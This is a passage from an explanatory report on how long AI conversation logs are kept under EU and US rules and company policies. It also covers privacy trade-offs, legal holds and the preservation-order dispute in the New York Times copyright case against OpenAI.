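When two companies hold copies of the same part, however, an investigator needs only the copy that lasts longest. A full reconstruction is therefore possible until the last copy of any necessary part is deleted. The agency could save the page text, and the reasoning text if the provider returns it, in its own log when it handles the request. All the parts would then last for 365 days, whatever the other companies did.

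Without those copies, the agency's transcript could still settle whether the traveller had asked for a cancellation, but probably not why the model cancelled.

### Legal periods for logs and for documents

European and American laws set several retention periods for AI records, but most do not apply to activity logs. The longer periods mainly cover documents about how a company designed, tested and approved the system, or how it handled an incident it already knew about.

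| Rule | Who keeps the record | What they keep | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 19 | Provider of a high-risk system | Automatic logs under its control | Six months |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(6) | Deployer of a high-risk system | Automatic logs under its control | Six months |
| EU AI Act, Article 18 | Provider of a high-risk system | Technical, quality and approval documents | Until 10 years after the system goes on the market |
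| EU code of practice, Measure 9.4 | Developers of the riskiest general-purpose models, if they sign | Information gathered about serious incidents | Five years from the incident or the documentation, whichever is later |
| EU code of practice, Measure 10.1 | The same developers | Descriptions of the model, its tests and its safeguards | 10 years after the model goes on the market |
| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Unredacted text of safety documents published with redactions | Five years |
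| New York RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | Unredacted text of safety documents published with redactions | Five years |

The EU rules on logs use nearly the same wording for providers (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, an unofficial reference site) and deployers (on the European Commission's *Article 26* page). Both require logs to be kept for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. The articles mention data-protection law in particular, which limits how long companies may store personal data. Financial institutions that fall under EU rules on internal governance keep the logs with their other regulatory documents.

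Both articles cover only logs under the company's own control, so they only partly solve the problem of the shortest period in a chain of suppliers. A firm that uses AI to screen job applicants would have to keep its own logs for six months, but Article 26 does not require it to collect logs from an outside search service or model supplier.

The duties also do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as toys, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Deciphering the EU AI Act*. According to the regulation's preamble, the dates moved because technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time.

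Many systems will be exempt for longer. Under the same regulation, a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If one unit is sold before that date, later units of the same type and model are exempt too. A recruitment system first sold in November 2027 could therefore be used for years without any duty under the AI Act to keep logs. Developers update AI software often, so how many systems stay exempt will depend on which updates count as significant. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

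Providers have to keep documents far longer. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 18* requires a provider to keep the technical documentation, the quality management system's records, and the papers from the approval process available to the authorities until ten years after the system goes on the market.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models also sets ten-year periods. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, promise to keep descriptions of the model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards for ten years. *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, a copy in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, covers the model documentation that all providers of such models need. Signatories keep earlier versions of that documentation for ten years too.

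Such documents help investigators identify some of the causes that Ezell and colleagues describe. An investigator could learn from them that a model had performed badly in tests against prompt injection, but not which web page the model had read on a particular afternoon. The items listed in Article 18 and Measure 10.1 also describe the model but don't include a snapshot of it, so nobody could run the old version again from the documents alone.

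Measure 9.4 of the code comes closest to preserving evidence of what a model did. A signatory's file on a serious incident should include a root cause analysis, with the outputs that led to the harm and the inputs behind them, and the signatory keeps the file for at least five years. But it only starts the file once it knows about the incident. If it keeps ordinary logs for 30 days and learns of the incident 40 days after it happened, the file may lack the most important evidence.

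Deadlines for reporting incidents have the same limitation. Under the code, a first report is due between two and fifteen days after the company learns of its model's involvement, depending on the harm. The final report, which includes the root cause, can come up to 60 days after the company resolves the incident. Suppose a company with a 30-day log learns on day 20 that its model took part in a serious cyberattack. It has to report by day 25, but it could still be investigating the cause months later. Someone therefore needs to copy the relevant entries by day 30.

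The American laws in the table also concern documents. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a developer may black out parts of its published safety documents to protect trade secrets or security, but must keep the full text for five years. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the same period for New York's RAISE Act, and the law firm Davis Polk reads the Act the same way.

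Some accounts of the New York law give a different period, as long as the developer deploys the model plus five years, because they describe an earlier version. The governor signed the amended text on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

A regulator could use the unredacted documents to check whether a developer had claimed secrecy to hide an embarrassing test result. The five-year rule would not help the traveller, since her conversation was never part of a published safety document.

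### What the AI companies keep

Where these laws don't apply, an investigator depends mainly on the companies' own policies. The retention periods below come from the policy pages of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

| Material | Company | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer chats that the user deletes | OpenAI | Permanent deletion within 30 days, with exceptions |
| Temporary chats | OpenAI | Up to 30 days |
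| Business requests through the API, in the abuse-monitoring log | OpenAI | Up to 30 days by default |
| Business requests under zero data retention | OpenAI, Anthropic | No storage after the answer, with exceptions |
| Managed agent sessions | Anthropic | No automatic deletion |
| Chats flagged as violations of the usage policy | Anthropic | Up to two years for the text, up to seven for the classification scores |
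| Chats that users release for training | Anthropic | Up to five years, in de-identified form |
| Gemini chats that human reviewers have read | Google | Up to three years, disconnected from the user's account |

Most of these numbers are maximums, while the legal periods are minimums. Under a policy of "up to 30 days", the company should delete the text by day 30 but may delete it sooner, so an investigator can't count on finding it on day 29. The percentages calculated earlier are therefore the best case for a company whose policy sets only an upper limit.

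The long retention periods also go to incidents that a person or an automated system has already noticed. A chat that Anthropic's classifiers flag is detected almost immediately, while a harmful chat that they miss gets no extension, although it may take much longer to come to light. This makes sense for combating known kinds of misuse, because it spares most users from long storage, but an investigator looking for unknown faults would choose nearly the opposite.

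A business customer can keep its own log for longer than OpenAI's 30 days, so the period it chooses often matters more to an investigator.

### Whether six months is enough

The EU's six-month minimum is a large improvement on a 30-day default. With an average lag of 90 days, it raises the share of incidents with a surviving record from 28% to 86%. A longer period would add almost nothing for mistakes that users notice within weeks.

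The minimum works less well for problems that stay hidden. If the median lag is 122 days, as in Mandiant's espionage cases, roughly a third of the records are gone by the time someone looks for them. A six-month log would also have lost its record of the January 2026 event that came to light in August, whatever the exact dates.

When harm builds up over time, a log kept for about 180 days covers the whole episode only if the episode and the delay in noticing it together last no longer than that. For the recruitment system that went wrong for 120 days, the log is complete if the company notices within 60 days of the last wrong rejection. If it takes 90 days, the records from the first quarter of the episode have already been deleted.

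In several high-risk uses, problems seem likely to be discovered slowly. A person who receives a bad credit score or a rejection usually sees only her own result, and may not suspect anything until she compares it with other people's. Short retention also limits annual audits. If a company keeps its logs only for the minimum period, an auditor who arrives in late December can examine decisions back only to late June, and will miss the busiest part of the year if the company hires most of its graduates in spring.

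The time limit for enforcement is much longer than the minimum for logs. The European Union's amending regulation gives the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for AI, five years from the end of an infringement to impose a fine. This limit applies to the systems the AI Office supervises itself, such as those a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If a company kept logs only for the minimum period, the logs of a one-day infringement would exist for about a tenth of those five years. The AI Office can order a company to retain data, but only data that still exists when the order arrives.

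Six months is only the legal minimum. The law also requires the period to be "appropriate to the intended purpose", which could well mean a year or more for a recruitment system. A provider that expects problems to be discovered slowly would have trouble arguing that six months is appropriate. But the provider makes this judgement itself, even though the logs might later become evidence against it.

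A company can keep some records longer than others. Suppose it keeps full transcripts for 180 days and short records of each run, listing the time, model version, tools called and final decision, for two years. With an average lag of 90 days, it would have the full transcript in 86% of incidents and at least the short record in nearly all of them. The short records would rarely explain a wrong decision by themselves, but they could show which model version made it and how many other people received decisions from that version. They would also contain far less of what people had told the system than full transcripts would.

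## Protecting the people whose conversations are kept

Nearly all the transcripts a company keeps come from people who were never involved in an incident. Deleting transcripts early protects these people, even though it makes the few incidents harder to investigate.

### The case for deleting early

OpenAI's *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* says that people increasingly bring sensitive questions and private concerns to AI. The company wants these conversations to have protection similar to legal privilege, which shields what clients tell their lawyers. This protection could also spare OpenAI some demands for its data, but leaked conversations confirm that people confide in chatbots.

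In early 2026 an independent security researcher found that Chat & Ask AI, a popular phone app, had left its users' messages exposed. According to 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations*, people had asked the app how to kill themselves painlessly, how to make methamphetamine and how to hack other apps. Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026) reports that the researcher counted 300 million messages from more than 25 million users.

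Chat & Ask AI is a "wrapper", an app that passes questions on to models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The messages leaked from the app's own database, so the model providers could not have prevented the leak by deleting their copies. Complete transcripts kept by a deployer help investigators, but they can also leak. If the messages had built up evenly over two years (an invented figure), deleting them after 30 days would have left about 12 million to expose instead of 300 million.

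Malwarebytes' *When AI chatbots leak and how it happens* (2025) describes a similar mistake at Vyro AI, which left a database server unprotected. People had downloaded the company's apps more than 150 million times. Users also publish conversations themselves, and deleting a provider's log does not remove those copies. *Chatbot Confessions* (Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues, 2026) analyses the private data in conversations that users chose to share.

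Courts and police can also demand stored conversations. Anthropic says it processes data requests from law enforcement agencies and governments, and OpenAI objected on privacy grounds when a court ordered it to stop deleting chats. Deletion protects users from intrusive searches, because a company can't hand over text it no longer has, but it also leaves users without transcripts they may need as evidence.

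Businesses also worry about reuse. Forlini (2026), in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, reports that some executives fear AI companies will learn their trade secrets and build competing products, but does not report a proven case. The heads of Microsoft and Palantir gave similar warnings in July 2026, although both companies sell products that could benefit from this fear. OpenAI and Anthropic say they do not train models on business customers' data. Still, customers can't easily check that promise, and a provider can't reuse text it never stored.

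It is harder to establish whether recording makes people ask less, because nobody can count the questions people decided not to ask. There is some evidence that storage requirements deter organisations. When Anthropic began requiring 30 days of storage for its strongest models, many companies had an "almost allergic reaction", according to an adviser quoted by Forlini. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* acknowledges that many customers, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models on those terms. In the same document, one customer says that holding the records itself allowed it to use AI in parts of its business where it otherwise could not.

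The Chat & Ask AI leak leaves unclear whether being recorded deters individuals from raising sensitive subjects. People asked about suicide even though the app stored their messages, but they may not have known that it did. Anyone who stayed silent for fear of being recorded would not appear in the database.

### What the GDPR requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes deletion the default. Under *data minimisation*, one of the principles in Article 5, an organisation may use only the personal data it needs for its stated purpose. Under *storage limitation*, it may keep data in a form that identifies people only as long as the purpose requires, with exceptions such as archiving in the public interest. Neither principle sets a number of days. Article 17 adds a right to *erasure*, which lets people require an organisation to delete data about them if, for example, the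 organisation no longer needs it.

Two exceptions to Article 17 matter most to investigators. An organisation can refuse to erase data that it needs to meet a duty under EU or national law, or to establish, exercise or defend a legal claim. Each exception covers only the data needed for that purpose.

The first exception should cover the AI Act's six-month logs once those duties apply. If a rejected job applicant asks on day 40 for the employer to erase everything about her, the employer can keep the log entries that the AI Act requires but must delete a spare copy of her CV that serves no other purpose. From about day 180, the employer needs another reason to keep the entries, such as that the system's intended purpose calls for a longer period.

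If she sues on day 150, the employer can keep the records it needs for the case. In a simple dispute, it may need only hers. If she alleges discrimination, the court may have to compare her with other applicants, so the employer may need to keep some of their records too. Article 18 of the GDPR also lets her ask the employer to keep data about her that it no longer needs, if she needs it for a legal claim, but she has to ask before the data is deleted.

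The two laws therefore conflict less than they might seem to. The AI Act sets a minimum period for keeping logs but doesn't specify most of their content, while the GDPR limits how much personal data goes into them. The employer could log an application number instead of copying the whole CV into every entry, but an investigator would then need the CV to be kept somewhere else.

An ordinary chatbot has no such minimum period, so the company has to justify the period it chooses. British guidance for law-enforcement bodies, which must keep logs of how they use personal data, is a useful comparison. In *How long can we keep logs for?*, the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data-protection regulator, tells these bodies to keep logs only as long as necessary, but to allow for internal investigations or criminal proceedings that may take longer.

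By the same reasoning, a chatbot company that can show complaints usually arrive within four months has a good argument for keeping logs for six months. It would have much more trouble justifying keeping them indefinitely in case somebody sues. Pustozerova and colleagues note that researchers have not yet studied in depth the trade-off between data minimisation and the value of detailed logs to investigators.

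### Keeping part of the evidence

Companies can also keep part of a record and delete the rest. Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot tells a patient to take one tablet a day when her prescription says two, and she complains five months later. What the pharmacy can find out depends on which part of the record it kept.

The pharmacy could replace her name with a code, such as P-417, and store the list matching codes to names separately. An investigator could still read the conversation and see whether P-417 had asked the same question before. If she complained, the pharmacy could use the list to find her conversation, which would otherwise be as hard to find as the de-identified training chats described earlier.

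Ezell and colleagues recommend coded identifiers for users and sessions. A patient may still identify herself in what she types by mentioning her employer or a rare illness. Removing such details protects her better but can also remove evidence of what caused the error, for example if the chatbot misunderstood the name of the illness. The GDPR still applies as long as the pharmacy can link the code to the patient.

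Another option is to keep only flagged conversations for longer. Suppose 100 of a million conversations contain a wrong dose. If a classifier flags 60 of those 100 and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others, the pharmacy keeps about 5,060 conversations and deletes the rest. A random sample of the same size would contain an average of about 0.5 conversations with a wrong dose.

These invented rates may be too optimistic, because a wrong dose can look like any other answer. The retained record may also be incomplete. Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* says Google may store suspicious prompts for up to 90 days, but for these models it does not mention storing the responses, which an investigator of the pharmacy case would need most.

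Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers could also keep logs longer in risky settings, before anyone has reported an incident. Their examples include agents that help with financial decisions or can make purchases. The pharmacy could do this for every conversation about doses, which would preserve the records of the 40 errors that the classifier missed. But it would then keep some of its most sensitive conversations the longest.

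The pharmacy could instead delete the text and keep only *metadata*, like the short records of each run described earlier. It could then warn every patient who had used a faulty model version, but it would not know which of them had received a wrong answer.

Metadata can be revealing too. Repeated visits to a suicide-prevention chatbot at three in the morning suggest that someone may be in distress, even without the text of the conversations. Because a rare combination of details can identify someone, Pustozerova and colleagues recommend that incident reports replace narrative text with standard categories, each broad enough to contain many cases.

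A fourth method is to encrypt each patient's records with a separate key. To erase a patient's records, the pharmacy destroys the key, which makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including those in old backups. An investigator with access to the key can read the patient's entire record until then, but none of it afterwards. Other patients' records remain readable. The pharmacy could also split the key with an outside trustee, so that neither could read the records alone.

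Destroying an encryption key makes a record unreadable only if every copy depends on that key. Google Cloud states that customer-managed keys do not encrypt the logs it uses to monitor abuse. A customer that destroyed its own key could therefore leave a readable copy in Google's log until that copy expired.

### Proving that a saved copy is genuine

The pharmacy could also delete its transcript and keep a *cryptographic hash*, a short value calculated from the exact text. The patient keeps the transcript. If she produces it later, anyone can recalculate the hash and compare it with the stored one.

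A toy version shows the principle. Number the letters from A = 1 to Z = 26 and start with a total of zero. For each letter in turn, multiply the total by 31, add the letter's number and keep only the last three digits. If the chatbot's answer was ONE, the calculation is:

- O: 0 × 31 + 15 = 15
- N: 15 × 31 + 14 = 479
- E: 479 × 31 + 5 = 14,854, which leaves 854

The pharmacy stores 854, the number calculated from the chatbot's answer, and deletes the answer. Five months later, it suspects that the chatbot said TWO. The same calculation gives 948 for TWO and 854 for the patient's copy, so only the patient's copy matches the stored number.

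If the patient has lost her copy, it cannot be recovered from the number 854. The word EAR also gives 854, and on average about 18 of the 17,576 possible three-letter combinations share each result. The toy is too weak for real use because a forger could easily find another text with the right number. A real hash function, such as SHA-256, has 2^256 possible results, and no practical way to find two texts with the same result is publicly known.

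A real hash can't restore a lost transcript, but someone might discover a very short text by hashing every likely answer until one matched. The pharmacy can prevent this by adding a long random number to the text before hashing it and giving that number to the patient with her copy.

Changing a single space produces a different hash, so the patient needs an exact digital copy, not a screenshot or a retyped answer. Her copy also has to contain everything an investigator will need, including tool results and the model version, as well as the words she saw. If only the pharmacy holds the hash, the pharmacy could replace it, so it should give the patient a digitally signed copy of the hash or deposit one with a third party. Even then, a match proves only that nobody has changed the text since the pharmacy hashed it, so the hash would still match if the software had logged the wrong model version.

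### Leaving the record with the customer

AI companies are now trying to monitor misuse without holding the conversations themselves. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Anthropic released as a public beta in November. A business customer stores its inputs and outputs in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Automated systems look for suspicious patterns across many requests and send the customer an alert that contains no prompts or responses. The customer's staff can then look up the conversations, which staff at Anthropic and the cloud provider cannot read.

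OpenAI has a similar system called Private Safety Processing. OpenAI learns only the category and severity of a problem, while the customer receives the full alert and can choose whether to share the conversations.

An investigator may get a complete transcript, but only if the customer cooperates. If a bank's AI agent harmed one of the bank's clients, the bank would control the main evidence in a dispute about its own conduct. If an attack used accounts at several companies, investigators would have to collect records from each of them. The alerts would help them decide where to look, but wouldn't show what the agent had done.

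This arrangement addresses the fear that AI companies will reuse the data, but it makes the customer responsible for security. The company behind Chat & Ask AI was also a customer of model providers, and the messages leaked from its systems. A large bank will probably protect its records better, but a small app developer may not.

### Zero data retention in 2026

Zero data retention gives customers stronger protection from the provider, but they cannot switch it on themselves. OpenAI requires prior approval. For its programming agent Claude Code, Anthropic offers it only to qualified accounts and enables it separately for each organisation (*Zero Data Retention*). If a developer signs in with a personal account, the agreement does not cover that session, so the provider may hold a record that the employer does not expect.

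The term "zero data retention" is also misleading, because providers can still keep some data under these agreements. Anthropic may keep flagged sessions for its usual maximum of two years. According to Anthropic, files uploaded through its file-storage service remain until the customer deletes them, and the agreement may not cover data sent to outside websites during a search. OpenAI's conversation, agent and file-storage services can also keep data under these agreements. An investigator should therefore ask which features the customer used.

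Under Anthropic's storage requirement of June 2026, text from Claude Fable and Claude Mythos is kept for at least 30 days by default, including when customers reach the models through another company's cloud (*Covered Models*). Anthropic says that the stored text is for spotting misuse across many requests and that its employees cannot read it by default. A small group of approved reviewers can read it in cases such as a safety flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access.

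Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI believed its new system would let it offer its most advanced models without retaining business customers' data. OpenAI still reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention from particular customers for particular models, with written notice. Retention also depends on the platform customers use to reach a model. Google Cloud logs all prompts and responses for up to 30 days when customers use Claude Fable, Claude Mythos or several of OpenAI's GPT models, unless the model provider approves an exemption.

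Anthropic has since relaxed its rule for some customers. Eligible organisations can use Fable with zero data retention in their internal business applications for a limited time, while they move to Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Some customers can therefore still use the strongest models without data retention, but providers increasingly want automated monitoring across requests in return.

Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that zero data retention may prevent a fuller investigation, but suggest that strict eligibility could reduce some kinds of incident, such as misuse. An invented calculation shows how far this could make up for the lost evidence. Assume that ordinary customers cause ten incidents per million requests, five through misuse and five through honest mistakes, and that screening customers prevents four of the five cases of misuse. With the average detection lag of 90 days used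 earlier, the results per million requests are:

| | Ordinary customers, 30-day log | Ordinary customers, 180-day log | Screened customers, zero data retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Provider still has a record | 2.8 | 8.6 | 0 |
| Provider has no record | 7.2 | 1.4 | 6 |

Screening leaves slightly fewer incidents without a record than a 30-day log does, but more than four times as many as a 180-day log. It also prevents four incidents, which no log does by itself. But nobody can learn much from the remaining six unless the customers kept their own transcripts.

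Screening also does little about honest mistakes, and it does not stop someone who steals an approved customer's login details. Anthropic says it has seen such thefts and that they are difficult to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour.

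## Stopping deletion once something has gone wrong

A company that deletes conversations early to protect its users must also be able to stop deleting them when a customer complains, a regulator asks questions or somebody sues, because it may need the records that remain. A *legal hold* is an organisation's own instruction to stop the routine deletion of possible evidence. A *preservation order* is the same instruction from a court or regulator, and neither can recover records already deleted.

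### How a hold works

In *Fujitsu v. Federal Express* (2001), an American appeals court held that the duty to preserve evidence begins when a party has notice that the evidence is relevant to a lawsuit, or should have known that it might be relevant to a future one. A hold can therefore be due before anyone sues. If the traveller whose flight the chatbot cancelled writes to the travel agency threatening to sue, the agency should start its hold when the letter arrives.

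The agency's lawyers would normally write the hold, but it has to reach the engineers who run the deletion software and the outside companies that have copies. The agency can instruct the monitoring company it pays, but it may only be able to ask the model provider to save its copy.

The engineers then have to find every automatic process that could destroy the evidence. These include processes that delete old chats, overwrite backups, or remove chats that users delete themselves. Compressing old logs or stripping out identifiers can also make a record unusable without deleting it. The agency should also save the system prompt and note the model version, in case either changes before anyone investigates.

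The simplest way to preserve a single conversation is to copy the transcript to storage that the deletion software can't reach. Preserving records is much harder when nobody knows yet which conversations matter, because the company has to either keep everything or find the relevant conversations before they're deleted.

Someone should also check that the hold works. The agency could create a test conversation due for deletion the next day and look for it a week later. For a larger hold, it could compare the number of conversations that reached their deletion date with the number that arrived in protected storage. If the numbers differ, the engineers have probably missed a process.

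A hold ends when the dispute is over, or earlier if the court or the other side agrees. The company then has to decide when to start deleting new records again and what to do with the ones it kept during the hold.

Any delay in starting the hold adds to the detection lag. If a company takes h days to stop deletion after someone becomes suspicious, the record survives only if L + h is at most R. With the average lag of 90 days assumed earlier, a ten-day delay cuts the share of incidents with a surviving record from 28% to 20% for a 30-day log, but only from 86% to 85% for a 180-day log. Companies that delete logs early therefore gain the most from starting a hold on the day suspicion arises.

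### Deadlines for reporting an incident

Incident-reporting laws also set deadlines that run from when a company learns that something has gone wrong. California's SB 53 gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York's RAISE Act gives them 72 hours. Article 73 of the EU AI Act gives the provider of a high-risk system up to 15 days to report a serious incident. The limit is ten days if someone has died and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

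Suppose a company copies the relevant logs only when it files its report, on the last permitted day. The table shows how soon after the incident the company would have to discover the problem for the logs to still exist.

| Rule | Time to report | Latest discovery with a 30-day log | Latest discovery with a 180-day log |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | Day 27 | Day 177 |
| California SB 53 | 15 days | Day 15 | Day 165 |
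| EU Article 73, general limit | 15 days | Day 15 | Day 165 |
| EU Article 73, death | 10 days | Day 20 | Day 170 |
| EU Article 73, critical infrastructure | 2 days | Day 28 | Day 178 |

A shorter reporting deadline helps save evidence because it makes the company look at its logs sooner. As with the EU's code of practice, no deadline helps if the log expired before the company discovered the incident. A company that starts its hold on the day of discovery loses nothing more while it prepares the report.

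Article 73 also protects the system itself. The provider has to investigate, but it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Suppose a recruitment system is rejecting qualified applicants, and the engineers rewrite its system prompt to see whether the fault disappears. If they overwrite the old prompt, nobody can test it later. Article 73 would require them to tell the authorities first, though not to wait for permission. They could avoid the problem by testing the new prompt on a copy of the system.

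Article 73's requirement to leave the system untouched does not mention logs. A provider could comply with it while its software kept deleting the records of what the system had done.

### The order to keep everything

A copyright case in New York involved a hold on deleting conversations when nobody knew which ones would matter. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on 27 December 2023, and other news organisations followed. They allege that OpenAI trained its models on their articles without permission and that ChatGPT reproduces the articles in its answers. OpenAI says the training was fair use, an exception in American copyright law, and that people do not use ChatGPT to read news articles. The stored outputs are the best evidence of what users received.

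In January 2024 the Times reminded OpenAI of its duty to preserve evidence, including the outputs of its models. OpenAI replied in February that keeping all ChatGPT inputs and outputs indefinitely would be inappropriate and not feasible. According to OpenAI, the Times then raised no objection for ten months. When the news organisations asked for a preservation order in January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI keep everything, but asked whether the company could set aside or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete.

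The news organisations tried again in May. Wang's *Order* of 13 May 2025 directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" from then on. The order covered chats users had deleted and data that privacy laws might require OpenAI to erase. Wang explained that OpenAI had still not said whether it would save this data without an order, and that the number of deleted conversations appeared to be significant.

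OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider, arguing that it already kept tens of billions of conversations, so the deleted ones would add nothing useful. That is true only if the deleted conversations resemble the ones it kept. Wang refused in an *Order* of 16 May 2025 and repeated an example from the January hearing, in which a user finds a way to get Times articles past the paywall, hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete all of their chats. If many users did this, a sample of the surviving chats would miss the conversations that mattered most.

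The order came 503 days after the Times sued. OpenAI normally deletes API logs after 30 days, so by then routine deletion would have removed the logs from the first 473 days, or 94% of the period.

### OpenAI's objection

In an objection dated 3 June 2025, OpenAI asked District Judge Sidney Stein, who presides over the case, to cancel the order. The company argued that the news organisations had no evidence that people delete chats to cover their tracks, and pointed out that they had admitted it was hard to make ChatGPT produce their articles. It also said they had implicitly conceded that at least 99.994% of the data had nothing to do with their claims, though that would still leave up to 60,000 relevant conversations in every billion.

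OpenAI also argued that the burden was out of proportion to the benefit. It said full compliance would take months of engineering work and force it to break its promises to users who had deleted intimate conversations or business secrets. It denied deleting anything in response to the lawsuit, and complained that Wang had issued the order a day after the accusation, before the company could reply.

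OpenAI's argument about the API was stronger. API customers cannot select individual logs for deletion under the standard 30-day policy, so they could not have deleted particular logs to hide copied articles. The example of the user with a guilty conscience therefore didn't justify keeping API logs. The news organisations might still have wanted those logs, because an app built on OpenAI's models could also reproduce an article.

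Stein rejected the objection on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), Stein considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete data because they might be using ChatGPT to infringe copyrights. This is a low standard, because it required only a reasonable possibility, not proof, that deleted chats were different.

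At a hearing in May, Wang had endorsed a better test, proposed by OpenAI, which would compare a sample of chats marked for deletion with chats that the company would have kept anyway. Such a test can show whether a broad hold is worth the burden, but OpenAI could run it only because the order had preserved the deleted chats. The result is blacked out in the public version of the news organisations' later court papers.

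The two sides eventually agreed to end the broad hold. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended the duty to save new data as of 26 September 2025, after 136 days, but OpenAI still had to keep what it had already set aside. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports that this requirement did not apply to data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom, and that OpenAI would keep saving outputs from certain agreed accounts. A chat that an American deleted in July 2025 could therefore still be in OpenAI's protected storage a year later.

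### Twenty million conversations

The news organisations still had to negotiate for access to the preserved logs. They asked for a sample of 120 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI, which says they had first demanded 1.4 billion, offered 20 million and argued that its costs would rise with every extra record. The news organisations accepted the 20 million as a first step.

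OpenAI then declined to hand over the whole sample. According to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, the company proposed to search for conversations that involved the news organisations and produce only those. Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million with identifying details removed. In a memorandum of 10 December 2025, OpenAI argued that disclosure on this scale was inconsistent with the rule that demands for evidence must be proportionate, and that Wang had downplayed users' privacy concerns.

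Stein upheld Wang's order on 5 January 2026. Stein reasoned that users had voluntarily given their conversations to OpenAI, so their privacy interest was weaker than that of people whose phone calls the government had secretly recorded. He also noted that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a court to choose the least burdensome way of producing evidence.

OpenAI had already delivered the sample in December, after an AI tool blacked out more than 19 billion pieces of text, or about 950 per conversation. At a hearing in January, Wang called the result "unusable". OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions on 22 January, a week before the period for gathering evidence ended. The news organisations say many of their names and web addresses were still missing.

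Those missing names matter because relevant conversations are rare. If OpenAI's figure of 99.994% also applied to the sample, at most 1,200 of the 20 million conversations would concern the news organisations' claims. An expert would look for them by searching for a newspaper's name or web address.

### Another 88 million

OpenAI also had two older collections of conversations, one of 78 million and one of 10 million, and had already removed identifying details from both. It built them for Project Giraffe, its work on stopping models from reproducing their training text. The news organisations pressed for them after questioning an OpenAI employee, Vincent Monaco, in January 2026.

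On 9 March, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over both collections. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) described the 88 million conversations as "recently discovered". *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that they predate a filter OpenAI introduced to block the reproduction of protected books and articles. They should therefore show more clearly than later chats what the models would produce without the filter.

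But the older collections cannot replace the smaller sample of 20 million. The news organisations say the older collections contain no answers that ChatGPT wrote after fetching pages from the web. The smaller sample does contain such answers, so it remains the organisations' main evidence that ChatGPT copied articles it had just looked up.

OpenAI had told the court that the older collections came from the same source as the sample and were incomplete, unrepresentative and irrelevant. In May 2026 it added that the news organisations had been able to inspect the collection of 78 million since April 2025, on a computer set up for examining training data. They reply that this makes no sense, because OpenAI had spent months opposing the collection's release. If OpenAI is right, the news organisations had access to evidence for a year without knowing what it was. A hold should therefore include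 a list of what the company has saved and where, so that the other side can find it.

Monaco had appeared as OpenAI's official witness, whose answers count as the company's own. In the *Opinion & Order* of 7 April 2026, Judge Wang found that Monaco had not prepared properly, having spent between two and five hours on preparation and spoken only to lawyers. Wang also found that OpenAI's lawyer had impeded the questioning by objecting more than 200 times. OpenAI had agreed to make Monaco available for another three and a half hours, and Wang postponed any decision on sanctions. Wang did not rule in that opinion on whether OpenAI had deleted logs in breach of the order.

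### The request for sanctions

On 9 July 2026 the news organisations suing OpenAI asked the court to penalise the company (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They allege that OpenAI misled the court for two years about its ability to search its logs, and that it destroyed evidence or made it inaccessible. OpenAI disputes their account.

The news organisations allege that on at least 24 occasions after the Times sued, OpenAI compressed tens of billions of ChatGPT logs, making them unsearchable. OpenAI keeps its logs in searchable tables for 30 days, then deletes them or compresses them for longer storage. In May 2025 Monaco stated that the company could not search a large set of logs for particular content, even after decompressing them. The news organisations answer that Project Giraffe involved such searches, and that OpenAI also searched its API logs for examples from the Times' complaint shortly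 after the paper sued.

Compression is less final than deletion. OpenAI planned to retrieve and decompress old conversations for the sample of 20 million, so it could recover at least some of them with extra work. Searching each new batch during its 30 days in the tables might have avoided that work, and the news organisations say they asked for this early in the case.

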